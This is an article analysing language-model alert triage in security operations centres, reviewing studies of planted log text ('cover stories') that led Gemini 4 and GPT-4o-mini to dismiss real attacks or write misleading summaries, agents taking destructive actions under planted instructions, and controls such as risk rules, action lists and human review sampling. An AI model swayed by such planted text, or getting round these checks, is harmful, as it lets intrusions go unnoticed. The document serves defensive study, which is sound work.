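Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four-day campaign, which may have made the main result look better. The advice to trust clear signs in a single alert also suits the web scans that dominated the campaign. However, with the same instructions, AIDA missed only one of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario that had a wider range of attacks.

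### Planted text could satisfy the Judge

Tsegai and colleagues report no test of AIDA with planted text. They acknowledge in their ethics discussion that AIDA may decide wrongly when someone has manipulated the evidence.

The separate contexts may offer little protection, because all three models read the same log entries. The Adversary doesn't see the Strategist's reasoning, but it still reads the attacker's text. The Judge must have a positive, innocent explanation to dismiss an alert, and a cover story supplies one. The Judge may also dismiss an alert because its contents show no sign of an attacker's tools, although the attacker wrote some of those contents.

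The Executor records which search produced each result but not who could have written each field, so AIDA cannot reliably keep the visitor's text out of the evidence for dismissing an alert.

### Rules that act before the model

The complete pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* puts the main restrictions in code. Detection software gives each person, device or service a risk score between 0 and 1. When a new signal of weight *w* arrives, the score *r* becomes

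1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the score from zero to 0.75, a third raises it to about 0.88 and a fourth to about 0.94. Signals from frequently firing rules carry less weight, and the score halves every six hours. Some of the risk spreads to linked accounts and machines.

Fixed rules then decide what happens to each alert:

- Rare, severe signals, such as a program escaping from the isolated environment it should run in, go straight to analysts.
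- Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go straight to analysts.
- Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts, and the software closes one only if the model calls it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

In the example above, four signals would put the alert beyond the model's reach, but three would not.

Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks, of which the detection software found 127. The first two rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's answer. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which missed none of them and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

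The protection of the 102 attacks is the more dependable result because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with one of his small trained models, the smaller model lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks, but the other 102 still reached analysts.

The perfect result on the 25 attacks is weaker evidence, because a model that lost one attack in nine would have about a 5% chance of losing none in 25. Canale later generated three new simulated periods, in which the software detected 128 attacks and Gemini 4 lost four of them.

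Gemini 4 also made many mistakes that happened to do no lasting harm. In the first three periods, it closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but every attack had another alert that stayed open. In a small test, an attacker wrote a cover story for one alert in each of seven attacks and revised the text after each verdict. It persuaded Gemini 4 to close two of those alerts, but both attacks still had other open alerts. An attack that triggers only one alert has no such protection. Gemini 4 first kept the only alert for an eighth attack open, then closed it in Canale's rerun without any cover story.

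### A confidence threshold is a weaker rule

The third rule relies on the model's stated confidence. In the first three periods, the conditions on closure kept Gemini 4 from missing four attacks but added 2.5 false positives a day. The confidence threshold never stopped Canale's small trained models from closing an alert, because their stated confidence was always 0.9.

The Google models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a forecaster who says 50% every time.

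Canale also added the risk and confidence limits to the simpler triage system he had tested first. Flash-lite then lost 11 of 39 attacks instead of 17, but false positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Against an attacker with eight attempts, the limits cut the success rate of cover stories from 56% to 30%. Some cover stories therefore made the model confident enough in a wrong verdict to close the alert.

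### Faster containment, fewer attacks contained

Canale also simulated a company that let the model's verdicts trigger a response. A "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolated the affected account or machine at once, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person. He compared this with a policy in which a person reviewed every alert:

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic response |
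|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The median response times cover only the attacks that each policy contained, because the others have no response time. Automatic response acted faster on the 17 attacks it contained, but it contained 15 fewer. Two of its 16 daily actions also hit harmless activity. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.95 reduced this only slightly, to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14.

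At $50 each, skipping 70 reviews would save $3,500 a day. The simulation scored a day and a half of activity, so the company failed to contain about ten more attacks a day. If each cost more than $350, the losses would exceed the savings, before counting the benefit of faster containment. A real company has far fewer attacks among its alerts, so it would save many more reviews for each attack it failed to contain. Canale's description of the simulated reviewer also includes a delay but no mistakes, which favours human review.

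The simulation lets the model both contain attacks and close alerts. A SOC could allow only containment. The model would then isolate a machine immediately when it was confident of an attack, and a person would review every "benign" verdict. This should keep much of the speed and stop the model from closing alerts on real attacks, but it would save fewer reviews, and the model could still isolate machines that weren't under attack.

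### A closed list of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, restrict what a model can do, not how it dismisses alerts. In their October preprint, the model can only choose from a list of actions instead of writing commands: block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared by the management software. The software checks details such as the format of an address, then builds the command from a template.

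A separate filter uses a language model to screen text before it reaches the main model, then screens the main model's answer. Koutidis and colleagues tested it with phi4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 200 adversarial texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 25.0% of the adversarial texts. The filter raised this to 94.5% and blocked only one ordinary line.

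The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because text that passes the filter needs three model calls in sequence. This is acceptable for an alert that would otherwise wait minutes for an analyst. Using a smaller model to decide which texts needed the full filter cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

The adversarial texts are weak evidence of how the filter would handle a cover story. The researchers took harmful requests from public collections, placed them inside log entries, and sometimes disguised them with encoding or lookalike letters. The filter caught all ten texts that imitated a system message. It is instructed to distinguish logs that describe events from logs that contain orders. A cover story is a false description of an event, so the filter would probably let it through.

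### Doing nothing needs no permission

The closed list has no entry for taking no action, but the model can simply propose nothing. It has no entry for escalation either.

In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues sent the system 14 alerts about a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker controls a machine remotely. The model proposed only one action, stopping a process, but it named the wrong target, and the software's checks would have rejected the proposal. For 14 alerts about an abused account, the model proposed four times to block an address but never to disable the account.

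Koutidis and colleagues say their controls contained both failures. The controls prevent a badly chosen command from causing damage, but they don't make the model respond to the attack. In the first case, the attacker would have kept control of the machine. In the second, the attacker could have used the account from another address even after an analyst approved the block.

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a system with a similar gap. It checks each action that a model proposes against records such as a list of critical machines, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. In tests on 50 synthetic incidents, a GPT-4 agent without these checks took destructive or incorrect actions in 14% of cases with unusual but low-risk activity, and in 22% of cases with planted instructions or false evidence against the organisation's own machines. Agent-Lock reduced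 both rates to zero, but blocked 6% of valid responses to real threats.

Agent-Lock has nothing to check when the agent proposes no action. When Agent-Lock blocks a valid response, the agent receives an error and the attack continues. Refusing by default is sensible when the agent proposes shutting down a critical server, but an unresolved alert should go to a person by default.

A SOC can remove this gap by requiring permission to close an alert. Each alert would stay open until the evidence met the closing rule, and it would go to an analyst if a proposal was missing, a target was rejected or the time limit expired. An alert should also stay open and go to an analyst when a filter blocks its text. When Koutidis and colleagues' filter does this, it returns a standard refusal and the main model never receives the alert. If other software treated that refusal as a completed analysis, an attacker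 could hide an attack by triggering the filter.

### Attacks kept, work added and reliance on detection

The available results measure different parts of the problem:

| Design | Attacks kept | Work for analysts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's booking rule | Untested | 105 of 110 alerts in the invented example | A rule that raises the alert, and accurate bookings |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 218 of 225 attack alerts | 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for standard approaches | An existing alert, and searches that find related activity |
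| Complete pipeline (Canale) | 127 of 127 detected attacks, then 124 of 128 in fresh simulations | About 124 alerts a day in the first three periods, compared with 162 without the model | Detection software that finds attacks and gives them high risk scores |
| Closed list of actions (Koutidis and colleagues) | Not measured | Approval of every proposed action in the live test | An existing alert, and a model that proposes a response |

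AIDA and, in the fresh simulations, Canale's pipeline both kept about 97%, but the two figures are barely comparable. AIDA's is a share of alerts from replayed logs, several of which can belong to one attack, while Canale's is a share of whole attacks. Canale's simulated company is also attacked so often that its analysts receive far more alerts about real attacks than most analysts would.

Both figures leave out attacks that never raised an alert. When Canale included these, his pipeline kept 61% of attacks in the first three periods and 57% in the fresh ones. The pipeline did much worse on attack types that he hadn't used to tune the rules. In the first three periods, it kept 14 of 81 attacks of those types (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks of the types he had used (88%).

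Better detection also made the model's mistakes less harmful. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 triage kept 37% of all attacks when it ran after the simpler detection system, and 67% when it ran after the system that linked related accounts and machines. Both setups produced 3.3 false positives a day.

A SOC with similar gaps could catch more attacks by writing a missing detection rule than by refining its rules on closing alerts. Canale added checks for unusual volumes of data leaving databases or moving between sites, and the share of attacks detected in the first three periods rose from 61% to 69%. That is about 17 more attacks, with no increase in false positives, although he wrote the checks after seeing which attacks the pipeline had missed.

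## Human review of recommendations to do nothing

Even careful rules for closing alerts will dismiss some real attacks, and many SOCs rely on a person to catch them. Whether anyone reviews those dismissals depends on which of the model's outputs need approval.

### Why dismissals escape approval

Vendors usually attach approval to disruptive actions, such as taking a server offline. Closing an alert disrupts nothing, so it seems safe to automate.

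*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. A manager who expects more blame for a wrongful outage than for a missed attack has a personal reason to require human approval for actions that could cause an outage rather than for recommendations to do nothing.

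The workflow has the same bias. An escalated alert goes to a second person, who may notice a mistake, but no one else sees a closed alert unless the SOC assigns someone to check it.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend human review for "high-impact decisions" and before a SOC decides not to escalate based on a model's summary. They don't define "high-impact" or test how well reviewers perform. A sensible definition would be based on the cost of a wrong decision rather than how disruptive the decision is. Taking the shop's website offline unnecessarily costs $20,000 and missing a successful attack costs $500,000, so closing the SQL injection alert is the higher-impact decision.

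### Ways to review a dismissal

A SOC could require a person to approve every dismissal above a set severity level. The severity should come from the detection rule or the importance of the machine rather than the model, because text that leads the model to call an attack harmless could also lead it to lower the severity. This policy could miss serious intrusions that begin with minor alerts, such as the web errors from a scan.

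Random sampling can extend human review to minor alerts. Software picks some of the day's closed alerts at random, and an analyst investigates them again from the start. An attacker can't lower an alert's chance of being picked by making it look ordinary. But the review happens after the alert has closed, which may be too late to prevent damage.

A second analyst could also confirm each dismissal. Similarly, a SOC analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) said their SOC releases playbooks only after at least two people have approved them. Reviewing playbooks this way is efficient because one playbook may close thousands of alerts. For individual alerts, the second analyst contributes most if they don't know what the first one decided.

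Finally, the software can hide the model's advice until the analyst has looked at the raw evidence and recorded a provisional verdict. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, warns that delaying recommendations can lead analysts, especially experienced ones, to trust the system too little. Its assistant instead shows evidence for and against each possible type of event without recommending one.

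Explanations are a less dependable safeguard. According to research that Liu and Gao cite, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For the shop's alert, an analyst could check a link to the matching booking in seconds, but a fluent paragraph on why the traffic looks routine would take much longer to check, and an analyst in a hurry might just believe it.

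### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues measured it in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets compared each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

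On the easier trials, participants had enough information to check the AI's advice themselves. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and members of the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The raw rates are lower, at 3.9% for cadets (20 of 516 trials) and 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592), because they also include trials in which the AI was right.

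The study counted participants as following the AI's advice only when they switched answers. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the trial didn't count, even though the AI had confirmed a mistake. A SOC's model could also confirm a mistake by agreeing with an analyst who has misread an alert.

The cadets' lower rate suggests that training may help, but the experiment can't show that it does. The two groups took the test three years apart and may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't account for. All the participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Analysts who see "no action needed" at the top of the screen don't commit to an answer first, so they might accept wrong advice more often.

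A vendor's accuracy claims could make this worse. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing.

Professionals doing familiar work make these mistakes too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

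In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one. Because the AI was correct in many of the 560 assessments, experts must have accepted wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Some experts might have changed their estimates on a second look without AI, but the study had no second unaided round to measure how many.

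Time pressure didn't make these errors more common. There were 19 with a ten-second countdown and 19 without, but their average size was about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. More experienced staff relied less on the AI. Overall, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth, so removing it would probably have done more harm than good.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on automation bias and concludes that its strength depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. In one randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If a SOC's interface lets analysts agree with "no action" in one click but requires a written report to escalate,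 it encourages them to agree. Asking for the same short note in both cases would remove some of that pressure.

Reliable advice can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for triage, because "no action" is usually right. The shop's reviewers might approve 90 correct dismissals in a day for every two that hide an attack.

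### Evidence from security teams

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from SOCs in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. When asked about five risks of language models, participants rated over-reliance the highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One SOC manager said that because the tool works well, somebody could skip a check, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anybody noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify the model's output.

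Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others expected junior staff to benefit most from using one. If both are right, assigning junior Tier 1 analysts to review the model's recommendations gives the job to the people least able to do it. These are the opinions of people who chose to discuss the subject, and they don't show how often reviewers fail.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four styles of explanation in a controlled alert-triage study and recorded when participants changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. Such a change may correct a mistake or introduce one, so the number of changes doesn't measure how often people accept false advice to do nothing. Thurner and colleagues propose a future experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts with and without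 a model, under time pressure and with varied outputs.

There is therefore no established figure for how often security analysts accept a mistaken recommendation to do nothing. The rates for aircraft and tumour cells are only rough substitutes.

A SOC can measure how often its analysts wrongly approve recommendations to do nothing by running a reliance drill. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes these drills, in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI's output and checks whether people catch them. The SOC could stage harmless imitations of SQL injection, attach a recommendation to take no action to each, and count how many its analysts approve. Because the attacks are staged, a failed drill leaves no intruder on the network. If analysts approved 9 of 50, the rate would be 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%.

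### Two checks that can fail together

Suppose a model gives unsafe advice on 20% of attacks, as GPT-4o-mini did with forged authority under constrained output. Suppose also that reviewers accept 18% of that advice, about the rate for the public in the aircraft experiment. The share of attacks that get past both is then

0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036, or 3.6%

The apparent large improvement on 20% depends on the two checks being independent, which means that whatever misled the model doesn't also make the reviewer more likely to accept its advice.

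The assumption fails if the reviewer reads a summary that the same model wrote from the same log. Planted text manipulated up to 96% of GPT-4o-mini's summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, and a manipulated summary could omit the attack, play it down or conclude that no action was necessary. The shop's reviewer might read about an ordinary product search and never see the database commands. Even a careful reviewer would approve the recommendation to do nothing, because it follows from that summary.

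Summaries can mislead reviewers even without interference from an attacker. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced factual errors.

To see how much this matters, suppose that reviewers accept 18% of unsafe advice when they read the original evidence and 90% when they read only a misleading summary. The 90% is invented, but the effect is large for any high figure. The last column assumes ten attacks a day in the shop and 90 correct dismissals:

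| What the reviewer reads | Unsafe advice accepted | Attacks that pass both checks | Attacks among closed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence every time | 18% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| A misleading summary half the time | 54% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| A misleading summary every time | 90% | 18% | 2.0% |

Only the first of these meets the cost rule's looser limit of 1%, and none meets the strict limit of one in 10,000. In the last case, reviewers catch only a tenth of the model's errors, although the SOC can truthfully report that a person approved every dismissal.

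Reviewers need to read the original log entries in the SIEM rather than rely on the model's answer for them. They also need evidence that the attacker couldn't have written, such as the calendar of scheduled security tests, because a false explanation that the attacker put in a log entry can mislead people too.

### Keeping the workload within limits

Reviewing dismissals uses up the time the model was supposed to save. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that analysts with too many alerts can often investigate only a few, which makes real incidents easier to miss. If the shop's model recommends no action on 92 alerts a day, 90 harmless and two attacks, reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 7 hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer who spends the whole day approving dismissals of harmless alerts may also stop reading the alerts carefully.

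Severity limits and sampling let a SOC decide in advance how much time to spend on review. Suppose 20 of the 92 dismissals concern the customer database. The SOC could review all 20 and a random tenth of the other 72. Those reviews, about 27 in total, would take 2 hours and 15 minutes, and nobody would look at the remaining 65 or so dismissals.

A one-in-ten sample is a poor way to stop a particular attack, since it will miss any given alert 90% of the time. It is much better at exposing a repeated failure. If the model wrongly closes one low-severity attack alert every day, the chance that at least one of them enters the sample within 30 days is

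1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If reviewers recognise only 82% of the attacks they see, the chance of finding one is still about 92%.

A sample with no attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of closed alerts were attacks, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. So it takes around 300 clean reviews, or 25 hours of work, to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below the strict limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean reviews, or 2,500 hours. Sampling can reveal that a model is dangerous with fairly little work, but few SOCs could spare the time to prove that a model meets the strict limit this way.

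To make the sample more useful, the shop could use provenance records to review a larger share of the dismissals that relied on text from visitors and a smaller share of those that relied on a matching booking. It should still sample some of every kind, in case the records are wrong.

### What official guidance and the law require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Revision 3 of its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in April 2025. The guide contains recommendations, not legal requirements. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, under which an organisation should declare an incident when events meet criteria it has defined. A SOC that follows the guide could include in those criteria who may decide that an alert doesn't meet them, and what evidence that decision requires.

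Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills.

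These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Most SOC assistants will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category. An agent that looks for insider threats may be a harder case, because Annex III also covers some systems that monitor employees' behaviour.

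Where Article 14 does apply, it may do little to prevent bad approvals. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and partly depends on conditions there. A provider can warn analysts about over-reliance but can't give them more time for each alert. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that bias distorted a decision often requires knowing what the right decision was. A SOC usually learns whether it was right to close an alert only if somebody investigates the alert again.

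### After one manipulated dismissal

Suppose a reviewer samples one of the shop's closed alerts and finds that the model dismissed a real SQL injection because the browser name mentioned a scheduled security test. The shop should first treat the attack as a live incident and contain it. It should also stop closing this type of alert automatically, since the same text will probably lead the model to dismiss another attack.

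The reviewer should next look for other alerts that the model closed on similar evidence. Searching for the same network address or sentence is a good start, but an attacker can easily change both. A better search covers every closed alert in which the model relied on a browser name or accepted any claim of a scheduled test. It should go back to the day the model was first able to close such alerts, because the dismissal the reviewer found may not have been the first.

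The shop should reopen all of these alerts and have people review them without the model, which could make the same mistake again when it reads the same text. Its old summaries could also mislead the reviewers. The review can be quick in this case because a reviewer can compare the address, website and time of each alert with the security team's calendar, then fully investigate any alert without a matching booking. Reviewers should start with the most recent alerts and those involving the customer database, since the attacker may still be using that access.

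If the original logs no longer exist, the SOC can't confirm that the dismissal was correct. It should mark the alert as unresolved and check the affected machine for later signs of an intruder, such as new accounts or unusual data transfers.

The false explanation may also have spread beyond the alerts. The team should remove it from the assistant's case notes and correct any report to a vendor that classified one of these alerts as a false positive. It should also change the closing rule so that a browser name can't support a dismissal. Before letting the model close these alerts again, the team should run the reopened alerts through the new rule and check that every real attack reaches an analyst.
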